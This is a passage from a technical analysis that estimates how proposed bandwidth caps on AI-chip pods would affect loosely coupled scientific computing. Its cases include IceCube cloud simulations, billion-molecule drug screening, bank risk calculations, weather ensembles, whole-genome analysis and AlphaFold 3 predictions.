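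Volunteer computing is also cheap for scientists. Anderson estimates that a project with a throughput of one petaFLOPS costs about $100,000 a year to run, and that the same speed from Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million. But his cloud price is for ordinary processors, and by 2020 the list price of interruptible cloud GPUs was about $450,000 a year per petaFLOPS. That figure uses peak speeds, which real programs don't reach, so the true gap is wider than 4.5-fold, but it is probably nowhere near 420-fold. Volunteers' computers are slow to return results, however. In *A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing*, a drug-screening job that took 2.5 hours on the researchers' own machines took up to 10.8 hours on a volunteer network.

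The Open Science Pool, OSG's network of institutional computers, also runs its jobs on spare capacity, and a machine's owner can interrupt them at any time. *OSPool*, a user guide from the US research computing network ACCESS, explains that an interrupted job returns to the queue and starts over unless it has saved its progress. The pool therefore suits jobs that run on one node and either finish or save their progress within 20 hours. Researchers use it for image processing, DNA analysis, simulations repeated with different settings, and training many separate machine-learning models.

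Files larger than 1 GB reach jobs through a separate system that keeps copies in several places around the pool, so a popular dataset does not have to cross the country for every job. In effect, the pool handles its staging traffic with the same kind of caching that a capped pod would need.

### Fifty-one thousand GPUs for an afternoon

Physicists have used data-center GPUs in commercial clouds to run simulations for IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole with 5,160 light sensors buried deep in the ice. IceCube detects neutrinos, nearly massless particles that sometimes produce a flash of light when they interact with matter. To work out where a neutrino came from, physicists need to know how the ice scatters and absorbs light, so they simulate the paths of huge numbers of photons. Each photon travels until the ice absorbs it or it hits a sensor, and no photon affects another.

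On a Saturday in November 2019, just before a supercomputing conference, the organisers of an IceCube simulation bought all the GPU capacity then on sale from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Würthwein (2019) told a US government working group. *Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein et al., 2020) describes how they combined 28 cloud regions into a single pool with HTCondor, the job-management software that the Open Science Pool also uses. The pool peaked at about 51,500 GPUs of eight models, with a combined peak speed of 0.38 exaFLOPS. The run lasted a little over three hours and used 97,300 GPU-hours. CENIC, California's research and education network, reported that the pool did about a week's worth of IceCube simulation in one hour.

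Sfiligoi and colleagues could not disclose what they paid for the 2019 run. They estimate that interruptible machines like theirs would have cost just under $20,000 an hour at the peak, and their prices imply a total just under $40,000. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week run that did more than four times as much computing as the 2019 run for about $58,000. In 2019, persuading the providers to rent them so many GPUs took more effort than any of the engineering. Staff also had to stop thousands of machines by hand because they did not shut down at the end.

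The run is strong evidence that tens of thousands of GPUs can do useful work without communicating with each other, but it offers little evidence about slow links. The team had already copied the input files to storage in many cloud regions and built the software into each machine's startup image. Jobs read from and wrote to nearby storage, and the team retrieved the results after the run. In tests, a region's storage had supplied data at more than 125 GB/s, a thousand times Lucid Computing's cap. Sfiligoi and colleagues say they left the problem of moving data for later.

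IceCube did have that problem. Its simulation results normally go to central storage at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which nearly ran out of space in late 2022. *IceCube experience using XRootD-based Origins with GPU workflows in PNRP* (2023) describes how the collaboration had to modify its jobs to store some results elsewhere.

### Would either project fit under a cap?

Sfiligoi and colleagues chose IceCube partly because its jobs need only modest input and output, but they did not quantify this. Rearranging the bandwidth formula still gives the amount of data each job could move before a cap slowed it down. The table assumes that every GPU in the capped group is running a job.

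| Job | Time on one GPU | Scher and Thiergart: 125 KB/s, 128 GPUs | Sarbakysh and Moskvin: 1 MB/s, 2 GPUs | Same 1 MB/s, 72 GPUs | Lucid Computing: 125 MB/s, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home unit, at the fast end | 30 minutes | 1.8 MB | 900 MB | 25 MB | 3.1 GB |
| IceCube job on a V100 | 24 minutes | 1.4 MB | 720 MB | 20 MB | 2.5 GB |
| IceCube job on an H100 | about 6 minutes | 0.35 MB | 180 MB | 5 MB | 625 MB |
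| Open Science Pool job | 10 hours | 35 MB | 18 GB | 500 MB | 62.5 GB |

In the two columns with a 1 MB/s cap, the limit applies to input and output combined, while in the others it applies to whichever is larger. The last column again ignores Lucid's rule that pods may only serve models. Sfiligoi and colleagues measured the 24 minutes on a V100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The six minutes for an H100 are an estimate based on its peak speed, which is roughly four times higher.

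IceCube has very little margin under the strictest cap. If each job moved 10 MB, which most computing centers would consider trivial, a pod of 128 V100s would run at 14% of full speed, and a pod of H100s at less than 4%. The same jobs would run at full speed on the two-GPU node and under Lucid's cap. On a 72-GPU node limited to 1 MB/s, V100s would run at full speed but H100s would not. A single job can also be too small to use a whole modern GPU. *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022) reports tests in which several IceCube jobs shared one A100. If sharing lets the GPU finish more jobs per hour, it also increases the bandwidth needed.

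The number of atoms gives a rough size for a Folding@home work unit. Zimmerman and colleagues simulated one of the virus's enzymes, the main protease, in a box of water with 64,791 atoms in all. A position and a velocity for each atom take about 1.6 MB uncompressed, which is roughly what a computer must download. Suppose it returns the same amount at the end, along with 20 snapshots. The upload is then about 2.7 MB if the snapshots contain only the protein, or about 17 MB if they also contain the water. Larger proteins need larger files but take longer to simulate in about the same proportion, so the required bandwidth hardly changes.

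If each unit took 30 minutes, a pod of 128 GPUs would need 190 KB/s to 1.2 MB/s of bandwidth. Under the strictest cap, it would run at two-thirds to one-tenth of full speed. The other two caps would allow full speed, although a 72-GPU node that returned the larger files would set off Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hourly alarm.

An operator with its own pod wouldn't need the short work units that suit computers whose owners may switch them off at any moment. It could keep the final positions in local storage and start the next stretch from them, so only the snapshots would have to leave the pod. If these contained only the protein, the pod would need about 80 KB/s, which is below even the 125 KB/s cap.

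Open Science Pool jobs can be much larger. OSG's *OSPool* page describes a ten-hour job as ideal with up to 10 GB of input and 10 GB of output. That input figure is twenty times the one in OSG's guide. At those limits, a full pod of 128 GPUs would need 36 MB/s, under a third of Lucid's cap but nearly 300 times the strictest cap.

### The projects that never joined

All of these examples come from projects already selected for needing little bandwidth. Anderson writes that volunteer computing is a poor fit for workloads that move a lot of data per unit of computing or need extreme amounts of memory or storage. OSG asks researchers to get in touch before submitting jobs that each read or write more than 40 GB. Sfiligoi and colleagues picked IceCube because it used GPUs heavily and moved little data. A group whose work needed hundreds of gigabytes per hour of computing would have had little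 reason to ask volunteers, so it does not appear in these totals. The examples therefore show that some very large computations need almost no interconnect, but not how common such computations are.

Some computations that seem to need fast links can later be made to run over slow ones, as protein simulations were when researchers found a way to divide them. That took time and new mathematics. Pande's group published its first papers on Markov state models four years after Folding@home launched, and its first millisecond folding result six years after that. A laboratory facing a new cap could not count on finding such a method quickly, or at all.

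## Would parameter sweeps, drug screening and Monte Carlo simulation notice a cap?

Supercomputer centers also run loosely coupled work on a very large scale, though they have less reason than volunteer projects to favor work that needs little data, because their chips sit next to fast storage. Parameter sweeps, Monte Carlo simulations, drug screening and weather ensembles are generally thought to do a lot of computing on little data. Whether they do depends on how quickly the chips finish the work and how many of the results researchers keep.

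### Sweeps and random trials

An engineer running a parameter sweep might simulate a wing at 20 angles and 10 speeds, for a total of 200 runs. Each run needs two numbers of its own, plus a program and a wing design that a pod can load once and keep.

A cap could matter only for the output. If a full pod of 128 GPUs splits Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s equally, each GPU can send out 14 MB during a four-hour run, which is ample for the lift and drag at each setting. If the engineer also wants a 1 GB snapshot of the airflow from every run, each snapshot would take almost 12 days to send out.

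A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by running many random trials and averaging the outcomes. The IceCube photon simulations work this way. If f(x) is the outcome of one trial, N trials give the estimate

m = (f(x₁) + … + f(x_N)) / N,

with a typical error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many trials, which is why these simulations use so much computing. The data do not grow in the same way. Each pod can create its own random numbers from a starting number of a few bytes. At the end it only has to send the number of trials, the sum of the outcomes and the sum of their squares. Those three numbers take 24 bytes, however many trials the pod ran, and they are enough to calculate the estimate and its error across all the pods.

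Banks use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much they could lose. One common measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. The bank generates thousands of scenarios for tomorrow's prices and interest rates, values every contract in each one, and adds up the gains and losses. It then sorts the totals and reads off the loss at the worst 1%. Several pods can divide the contracts between them, but each pod has to return its total for every scenario, not just its own value at risk, because losses on its contracts may offset gains elsewhere.

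Suppose a pod values a million contracts, each described in 1 KB, under 10,000 scenarios. Loading the contracts takes 2.2 hours at 125 KB/s, but the pod can store them and afterwards receive only the changes. The total for each scenario takes eight bytes, so all the totals come to 80 KB and can be sent in under a second. To find out which contracts cause the losses, risk managers may want the value of every contract in every scenario. At four bytes per value, that is 40 GB, which would take 3.7 days to send at 125 KB/s, 11 hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s, and about five minutes at Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s. At 125 KB/s, a bank that needs answers by morning would have to keep the detailed results inside the pod and search them there.

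### Fitting billions of molecules to a virus

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket on the surface of a protein and blocking it. Molecular docking estimates how a small molecule would sit in the pocket and how strongly it would hold on. Chemists call each possible position a pose. To search for new drugs, they dock a whole catalogue of molecules and rank them by score. No molecule's score depends on another's, so the work is embarrassingly parallel.

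Glaser, Vermaas and colleagues (2021), in *High-throughput virtual laboratory for drug discovery using massive datasets*, screened over a billion molecules against each of two proteins of the COVID-19 virus, in under 24 hours per protein. They used up to 27,612 GPUs of the Summit supercomputer and docked an average of 19,028 molecules per second. The program searched carefully and produced 20 poses for each molecule. Glaser (2021), in *Structure-Based Virtual Screening and Data Analytics on Summit for COVID-19*, reports a catalogue of 1.3 billion molecules and 1.3 TB of result files per protein. The group bought 323 of the molecules and tested them in the laboratory.

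The second campaign was much larger and used a quicker method. In *EXSCALATE*, Gadioli, Vitali and colleagues (2021) docked more than 70 billion molecules against 15 pockets, over a trillion dockings in all, in 60 hours on two European supercomputers. *A Review on Parallel Virtual Screening Softwares for High Performance Computers* (2021) puts the catalogue at 71.6 billion. For each molecule, the program tried 256 starting positions, improved each one with a simple test of geometric fit, scored 30 of the resulting poses more carefully, and kept only the best score.

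Both groups used V100 GPUs. On Summit, each GPU docked about 0.7 molecules per second. Judging by the published speeds, the European machines contributed about 9,200 GPUs, and each docked more than 500 molecules per second. The second campaign was therefore nearly 800 times faster per chip, and each chip needed data at a proportionally higher rate.

Gadioli and colleagues stored the catalogue in a compact format that took 59 TB, or about 820 bytes per molecule. The machines screened one pocket at a time and their nodes had no local storage, so they read the catalogue 15 times, 885 TB in total. That averages about 445 KB/s per GPU over 60 hours. The rate is almost the same when calculated from the jobs, about 3,400 per pocket, each using 32 nodes for about five minutes.

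The size of the output is less certain, because the paper gives it as 7.3 TB in one place and 64 TB in another. The larger figure is 60 bytes per docking, which is about right for a score and a short text code for the molecule. Output of that size would add 32 KB/s per GPU. Storing all 30 poses for every docking would have taken 26,000 TB, which the group considered unfeasible. Since the program always produces the same pose from the same input, they could regenerate any pose they needed later.

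The table applies the formula from earlier to these numbers, with every GPU in the capped group docking.

| Campaign | Need per GPU, busier direction | 125 KB/s, 128 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, result files only | 0.7 KB/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summit, sending out all 20 poses | 11 KB/s | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EXSCALATE, as run | 445 KB/s | 0.2% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
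| EXSCALATE, sending out all 30 poses | 13 MB/s | under 0.01% | 4% | 0.1% | 13% |
| EXSCALATE, rearranged | 1.7 KB/s | 59% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Summit rows assume that molecules arrive in the compact format used in the other campaign. The second row also assumes about 800 bytes per pose, a size derived from the 26-petabyte figure. The last column again leaves out Lucid's inference-only rule.

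Careful docking fits under all three caps if researchers need only the result files, but the strictest cap leaves little room: a full pod would need 88 KB/s of the 125 KB/s available. On H100s, whose peak speed is about four times higher, the same work would need about 350 KB/s and would run at roughly a third of full speed under that cap. EXSCALATE as run would need 128 MB/s for a rack of 72 H100s, slightly more than even Lucid's cap allows.

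The last row shows how far a group could cut the traffic. The pod would dock each molecule against all 15 pockets before fetching the next, which reduces the input 15-fold. It would receive only the text codes, which average 46 bytes, and work out each molecule's three-dimensional shape itself. It would return only the most promising candidates. Together these changes would cut the traffic about 270-fold. They would take some extra processor time, which the 59% does not include, because Gadioli and colleagues prepared the shapes once in advance and could reuse them in later campaigns.

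A pod could probably receive just the ingredients and reaction rules and generate the catalogue itself, because chemists create many of these molecules on a computer by simulating known reactions.

Throwing away most of the results also loses useful data. *SARS-CoV2 billion-compound docking* describes a published dataset, computed on Summit and Google's cloud, of docked shapes and scores for 1.4 billion molecules against six targets. Other researchers can use it to study trends across molecules or to train AI models, and a list of the best few thousand would not serve either purpose.

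A program can create far more traffic than it needs to by reloading the same file. The docking program in the Summit campaign originally reloaded the protein's file for every molecule, and removing this and other repeated setup made it almost four times faster. The pocket files in the EXSCALATE campaign averaged about 2 MB. If a capped pod fetched a file of that size for every molecule at Summit's speed, each GPU would need 1.3 MB/s, nearly 2,000 times the traffic from its results.

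After docking, the Summit group rescored the poses with a machine-learning method. Glaser reports that this stage handled about 15,500 molecules per second on each six-GPU node, and that reading the pose files took about as long as the scoring. At 20 poses per molecule and 800 bytes per pose, a 72-GPU rack would need 3 GB/s if the poses came from outside the pod, or 24 times Lucid's cap. An operator would therefore have to run this stage in the pod that produced the poses.

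Newer screening methods may increase the need for data again. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Using molecular deep learning models on Aurora to accelerate drug discovery*, researchers now use AI on the Aurora supercomputer to screen large catalogues faster. A neural network that scores molecules faster than docking would also have to receive them faster.

### Simulated collisions and recorded ones

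Particle physics has both kinds of work. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, record what happens when protons collide. Their computing runs on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, a network of computing centers, and has three main stages. Simulation produces artificial collisions by the Monte Carlo method and follows the resulting particles through a model of the detector. Reconstruction turns the detector's signals, real or simulated, into particle tracks and energies. In analysis, physicists search the reconstructed collisions, or events, for the few that interest them.

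The stages differ mainly in how long a computer spends on each event. The following table shows how many processor cores each cap could keep busy, using round numbers for illustration rather than measurements from the grid.

| Stage | Data per event | Time per event on one core | Need per core | At 125 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | writes 1 MB | 200 seconds | 5 KB/s | 25 | 200 | 25,000 |
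| Reconstruction | reads 1 MB | 20 seconds | 50 KB/s | 2.5 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Analysis | reads 10 KB | 1 millisecond | 10 MB/s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 12.5 |

A pod of 16 servers with 100 cores each has 1,600 cores. On these assumptions, the strictest cap would leave nearly all of them idle even during simulation, which reads very little data but writes a full record of each event. The operator could avoid this by reconstructing the simulated events in the same pod and sending out only the 10 KB summaries. All 1,600 cores together would then need about 73 KB/s.

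This does not work for real collisions, because their data have to come in from outside the pod. If each event is 1 MB and takes one core 20 seconds to reconstruct, 1,600 cores would need 80 MB/s, which is below Lucid's cap but 640 times the strictest cap. For analysis, rearranging the work helps little unless the pod keeps a copy of the events and many physicists search the same ones.

A cap on AI chips would not necessarily affect parameter sweeps, drug screening or Monte Carlo simulation. Much of this work runs on ordinary processors, and Scher and Thiergart note that an agreement using the definition in US export controls could exclude most of those. That exemption would cover a bank that runs its risk calculations on ordinary processors, but not physicists who move their programs to GPUs. Those programs would also need more bandwidth because they would run faster.

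### Fifty forecasts at once

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting conditions grow over a few days. They therefore run the same model many times from slightly different starts, and call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. If 40 of 50 members produce rain on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 80%. Climate scientists use ensembles too. Running the members side by side is embarrassingly parallel because they don't exchange data with each other, but each member may itself be tightly coupled.

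A conventional forecasting model that divides the earth's surface into squares 10 kilometres across has about 5.1 million columns of air. If one ensemble member runs on 16 pods, each pod handles a patch of about 565 by 565 columns, with about 2,260 along its edges. With 100 levels of altitude and ten four-byte quantities per level, a pod must send about 9 MB to its neighbours at every step. If each step covers five minutes of weather and takes one second to compute, a 15-day forecast takes 72 minutes without a cap.

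The pods must wait for each exchange, so this case uses the formula for transfers that don't overlap with computing. At 125 KB/s, every step takes more than a minute and the forecast takes over three and a half days. Lucid's cap would slow the forecast by about 7%. Real models usually exchange wider borders, more than once per step. With ten times the traffic, the forecast would run at 58% of its uncapped speed under Lucid's cap.

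An operator could avoid this traffic by giving each pod a whole member, provided the member fits in the pod's memory. Sixteen pods would then produce 16 members in about 19 hours, the same time they would take to run the members one after another without a cap. A climate scientist who cares about how many runs finish in a month would lose little, but a weather service can't wait 19 hours for a forecast it used to get in just over one.

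AI weather emulators remove the coupling between chips. An emulator is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the process from its own prediction. Google DeepMind's GenCast is an emulator built to produce ensembles. Because an ensemble member can fit on a single accelerator, the only traffic that matters is staging traffic.

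Emulators are so fast that this traffic can be very large. A quarter-degree global grid has about a million points. If an emulator predicts 80 quantities at each point, one state of the atmosphere takes about 330 MB at four bytes per number. A 15-day forecast in 12-hour steps has 30 states, or 10 GB. If the emulator finishes in eight minutes, each accelerator produces 21 MB/s. A rack of 72 running continuously would need 1.5 GB/s, so it would run at only 8% of full speed under Lucid's cap. Under the strictest cap, the output of a single 50-member ensemble would take 46 days to leave the pod.

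Few users need all of it. A pod could receive one starting state, create the variations itself, and calculate the probabilities before sending anything out. Maps of ten quantities at every step, at one byte per point, would total about 310 MB for the whole ensemble. At 125 KB/s, the starting state would take 44 minutes to arrive and the maps 42 minutes to leave, so a forecast that takes eight minutes to compute would be ready after about an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s the whole process would take under 20 minutes, and at 125 MB/s the transfers would add only about five seconds.

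## Would genome analysis and protein-structure prediction notice a cap?

Drug screening and AI weather forecasting can work from small inputs, but genome analysis has to read about 50 GB of raw data for each human genome. Although this work is embarrassingly parallel, a fully used pod would need more data than any of the three caps allows in. Protein-structure prediction does much better under the caps if a very large database is stored close to the processors that search it.

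### From fragments to a list of differences

A sequencing machine reads DNA in hundreds of millions of short fragments, called reads, because it cannot read a chromosome from end to end. The reads are typically 100 to 150 letters long and come in no particular order. The usual standard is 30-fold coverage, meaning the machine reads each position 30 times on average so that occasional errors stand out. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so the machine produces about 93 billion in total, each with a reliability score.

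NIG's *Benckmark(NVIDIA Parabricks)*, a test by Japan's National Institute of Genetics, used 20 genomes with compressed files of 43 to 55 GB each. NVIDIA's *Clara Parabricks v4.4.0* lists compressed files of 72 GB and 69 GB for two genomes at 30-fold coverage. The calculations below use 50 GB per genome.

The analysis has four main steps:

1. Alignment. A program finds the place in a reference genome where each read fits best. Every read is independent, so several machines can each take part of the file.
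2. Sorting. The program puts the reads in order of position and marks repeat copies of the same fragment. It needs all of a genome's reads for this, because two neighbours on the chromosome may be anywhere in the original file.
3. Variant calling. The program compares the sorted reads with the reference and lists the differences, called variants. Each machine can take one chromosome, or a shorter stretch, and needs only the reads that belong there.
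4. Joint analysis. Researchers combine the results for many people, which for the first time requires data from different genomes.

If several machines align parts of one genome, they have to exchange almost the entire dataset before they can sort it. An operator can avoid this by keeping each genome on a single node for the first three steps, as NIG did. OSG lists read alignment as a good fit for its pool of scattered computers, but a genome's 50 GB of data is five times the input it considers suitable for one job, so its users have to split each genome into pieces.

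With each genome on one node, only staging traffic is left, and most of it is input. *GeNePi* (Marangoni, Furia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that an Italian genome center uses for most of its sequencing. A typical genome has about five million small variants, which at 200 bytes each would make a 1 GB file. The software's filters can cut the list to four or five for a doctor looking for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. The full 50 GB of input still has to come in, however short the final list is. If a laboratory also wants its aligned reads back, the node has to send out a file about as large as the input.

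Reading and writing data already limit the speed of this work on ordinary servers. *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines* (Samarakoon, Fournous and colleagues, 2025) found that GPUs repeatedly fell idle during alignment, probably because they were waiting for the disks, though the researchers could not confirm this because the software's code is not public. The data disks in NIG's H100 server could supply about 1.1 GB/s, nearly nine times what Lucid Computing's cap would allow an entire rack.

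### Nine genomes an hour, or one every five days

Marangoni and colleagues found that GATK, the standard free software, took about 17 hours to process a genome at 30-fold coverage on ordinary processors. Parabricks, NVIDIA's GPU version of the same programs, was 10 to 78 times faster, depending on the hardware.

NVIDIA's reported run times are much shorter than most independent ones. On four H100s, it reports 7.3 minutes for alignment and sorting and 4.2 minutes for variant calling, a total of about 11.5 minutes. More recently, it has advertised under ten minutes on four RTX PRO 6000 cards. NVIDIA measured both sets of results on its own machines and recommends using them only for reference.

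NIG needed 36 to 38 minutes per genome on eight H100s with an older version of Parabricks, and the GPUs were not fully busy. Samarakoon and colleagues ran ten genomes of varying coverage on eight rented H100s, and their bill implies about 55 minutes per genome. Newer software explains some of the gap, since Marangoni and colleagues found that a later version of Parabricks took 30% less time. They also found little benefit from using more than four GPUs per genome, so an operator with a long queue would do better to run two genomes at once on an eight-GPU node, with four GPUs each.

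Each cell in the table therefore gives a range, with the first number based on NIG's timing of 37 minutes on eight H100s and the second on NVIDIA's. Both numbers are based on the assumptions that each genome has 50 GB of input and that transfers overlap with computing.

| Chips at work | Cap | Genomes per hour without a cap | Bandwidth need | Speed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod of 128 | 125 KB/s | 26 to 168 | 360 MB/s to 2.3 GB/s | 0.03% to 0.005% |
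| One node of 8, rest of the pod idle | 125 KB/s | 1.6 to 10.5 | 23 to 146 MB/s | 0.6% to 0.09% |
| Node of 2 | 1 MB/s | 0.4 to 3.2 | 5.6 to 44 MB/s | 18% to 2% |
| Node of 8 | 1 MB/s | 1.6 to 10.5 | 23 to 146 MB/s | 4% to 0.7% |
| Rack of 72 | 125 MB/s | 15 to 94 | 200 MB/s to 1.3 GB/s | 62% to 10% |
| One node of 8, rest of the rack idle | 125 MB/s | 1.6 to 10.5 | 23 to 146 MB/s | 100% to 86% |

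The last two rows again leave out Lucid's inference-only rule.

A boundary limited to 125 KB/s admits one genome every 4.6 days, regardless of the number of chips. At 1 MB/s it admits one every 14 hours, and at 125 MB/s nine an hour. The two lower caps would delay a hospital with a single urgent patient as much as they would a research center, because the analysis cannot finish until the last reads arrive.

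Better software would make the mismatch worse. Samarakoon and colleagues split each genome into stretches and called variants in all of them at once. GPU use rose from 8–15% to 18–42%, and the faster of their two methods ran 245 to 329 times as fast as ordinary processors, up from at most 126 times. The bytes per genome stayed the same, so the bandwidth needed rose with the speed.

Few laboratories have enough genomes to keep a pod busy, however. The sequencing machine at Marangoni's center reads 22 to 25 genomes on each of two glass slides in about 44 hours, or roughly one genome an hour. At NIG's speed, a full pod of 128 H100s could keep up with 26 such machines. Keeping up with just one takes about 14 MB/s of bandwidth, which is a ninth of Lucid's cap but 14 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose and over 100 times the strictest cap. Even one laboratory's genome work would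 therefore break the two stricter caps, unless inspectors let the raw data in during the high-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models.

### Half a million genomes

National programmes have far more data. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of genomes from nearly all of the roughly half a million volunteers in the UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, at an average coverage of 32.5. At 50 GB each, the raw reads would come to about 25 petabytes (PB), or 25 million gigabytes. At 17 hours per genome on ordinary processors, the first three steps would take a single server about 950 years. A pod of 128 H100s would take about two years at NIG's speed and four months at NVIDIA's.

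Moving the reads across a single pod's boundary would alone take 6.2 years at 125 MB/s, 780 years at 1 MB/s and 6,200 years at 125 KB/s. The work divides perfectly between pods, so seven racks could finish in a year under Lucid's numerical limit. Finishing in a year under the strictest cap would require about 6,200 pods, or nearly 800,000 accelerators, almost all of them idle.

Joint analysis then reorganises the data from files that each cover one person's whole genome into tasks that each cover one short stretch of everybody's genome. Researchers often save a summary of each person's reads, merge the summaries into a database and then call variants for the whole group, as *CannSeek* does for cannabis plants. Even at 1 GB per person, the summaries for the UK Biobank would total about 490 TB, which would take 45 days to transfer at 125 MB/s. Some programs, including GraphTyper, which Carss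 and colleagues used, go back to the reads themselves, so they need access to all the reads a second time.

After the data are regrouped, the work can again be split into independent parts, one for each stretch of chromosome. *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals*, a study of height, regrouped the UK Biobank's joint results from 60,648 files into 1,196, each covering about 2.5 million letters. Carss and colleagues found about 1.12 billion reliable small variants. At two bits per person per variant, a table of them all would take up 138 TB, or about 115 GB per stretch. One stretch would take 15 minutes to load at 125 MB/s, 32 hours at 1 MB/s and more than ten days at 125 KB/s.

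This stage gains a lot from caching, because researchers run many tests on the same table. Carss and colleagues tested the variants against 764 disease codes and 71 measurements such as blood chemistry. If a pod loaded a stretch once and ran all 835 tests on it, each test would account for only 138 MB of traffic. The UK Biobank applies the same idea to the whole collection by having researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading petabytes. The analysis in *Mechanism of age-related accumulation of mtDNA mutations in human blood*, for example, ran on the UK Biobank's own online platform.

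### Genome analysis without AI chips

A cap on AI chips would probably not have affected most of the UK Biobank project. GraphTyper runs on ordinary processors. The other main program, Illumina's DRAGEN, normally uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular job. Samarakoon and colleagues found that DRAGEN aligned reads about as fast as Parabricks running on eight H100s, although Parabricks was faster at variant calling. Whether a cap would apply to FPGAs would depend on how the agreement defined an AI chip.

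Laboratories that use GPUs could also go back to ordinary processors. NVIDIA says its GPUs cut the computing cost of analyzing a whole genome by up to 50%, so by the vendor's own figure, switching back would at most double that cost. The analysis would also take about 17 hours instead of less than one. That delay matters for a critically ill newborn but very little for a study that takes years.

Genome laboratories don't necessarily need the most powerful chips either. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, analysing ten genomes cost $448 on eight H100s and $83 on four L4s, a much smaller NVIDIA GPU. The H100s were only 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. If an agreement capped only the chips best suited to training large models, laboratories could switch to smaller ones and might save money. They couldn't do this if the agreement also covered smaller chips, or if a shared computing center had only large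 ones.

### Protein structures and a 750 GB database

AlphaFold 3, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the complexes they form with other molecules. Its input is a sequence of amino acids, usually a few hundred letters long, which is very little data.

But the model also uses a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the protein with its relatives from other species. If two positions tend to change together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein. To find the relatives, a program searches databases of about 750 GB, or about 630 GB according to TACC (2026), a Texas supercomputer center. *From AlphaFold3 to AI Facilitation* (Morales, 2026) reports that this search takes over an hour on fewer than eight processor cores and needs no GPU. The prediction then takes under an hour on a GPU and doesn't need the databases.

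Morales helps researchers use the University of Wisconsin–Madison computing center that develops the HTCondor job software. The first setup there copied the databases to a machine for every job, so an hour-long search would need more than 200 MB/s on its own, well above Lucid's cap for a whole rack. Morales, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Running AlphaFold3 on Distributed High-Throughput Computing Infrastructure*, write that the databases had in effect confined AlphaFold 3 to systems with fast shared storage. Heavy use can slow even these systems, so NIH's *Alphafold3 on Biowulf*, a guide to a US government supercomputer, requires users to copy the databases to a local disk for large runs.

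The Wisconsin team separated the search from the prediction. It sent each search to a machine that already held the databases, while predictions could run on any suitable GPU in the Open Science Pool. It also saved every finished alignment for reuse. One laboratory wanted to test 20,000 human proteins against nine viral proteins, or 180,000 pairs. Computing new alignments for each pair would have taken about 720,000 core-hours. Computing one alignment for each of the 20,009 proteins took about 80,000 core-hours, with another 15,000 for processing afterwards.

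By June 2026, 70 users had run 526,776 AlphaFold 3 jobs in Wisconsin and on the pool, and the library held about 410,000 alignments. In October, HTCondor's *HTCSS Software News* (2026) reported that researchers were saving months of computing time. The figures come from the people who run the service, but anyone can check the main saving by comparing 20,000 × 9 with 20,000 + 9.

Both changes would help under a cap. The search can run on ordinary processors outside the pod, so the databases never have to cross the boundary. The saved alignments can stay inside the pod once they have arrived. Suppose each alignment is 10 MB, each predicted structure is 3 MB, and the pod is screening the 180,000 pairs. The table shows how long an average prediction would have to take, with every GPU busy, for the cap not to slow the pod. The 1 MB/s cap counts data going in and out together. The other two apply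 to each direction separately, so only the busier direction matters. In the last row, the busier direction is outbound, because each prediction sends out a 3 MB structure and brings in an average of only 1.1 MB of alignments.

| What crosses the boundary | 125 KB/s, 128 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s, 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alignments for every pair, scores only returned | 5.7 hours | 40 seconds | 24 minutes | 12 seconds |
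| Each alignment once, scores only returned | 19 minutes | 2 seconds | 80 seconds | under 1 second |
| Each alignment once, every structure returned | 51 minutes | 8 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |

Predictions take up to an hour, depending on the size of the complex. The strictest cap would therefore slow much of this work even with stored alignments, but it would slow genome analysis by a far larger factor. The 1 MB/s cap would slow only short predictions on large nodes, and Lucid's cap would slow almost no predictions.

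Even very large predictions can avoid coupling traffic. Predicting the structure of 24 copies of a protein bound together needed about 425 GB of GPU memory, far more than one GPU has. Morales's team ran the job on one machine instead of several by letting the GPU use the machine's main memory, which was slower but worked.

AlphaFold 3 might even qualify for Lucid's inference-only pods. In its prediction step, a trained model answers a request, and that request could include the alignment. But Lucid designed its filters and traffic estimates around text and images, so an operator would have to persuade inspectors to accept alignments and lists of atomic positions as well.

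Newer software moves the search onto the GPUs. *AlphaFast* reports predictions in 8 seconds per input on four GPUs, including the search. A pod of 128 GPUs at that speed would finish four predictions a second, and returning every 3 MB structure would take 12 MB/s, about a hundred times the strictest cap. The databases would also have to be inside the pod. Loading their 750 GB would take 100 minutes at 125 MB/s, nearly nine days at 1 MB/s and 69 days at 125 KB/s. Once they were loaded, a screening run that returned only a kilobyte of scores per prediction would need about 4 KB/s.

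## Would seismic imaging notice a cap?

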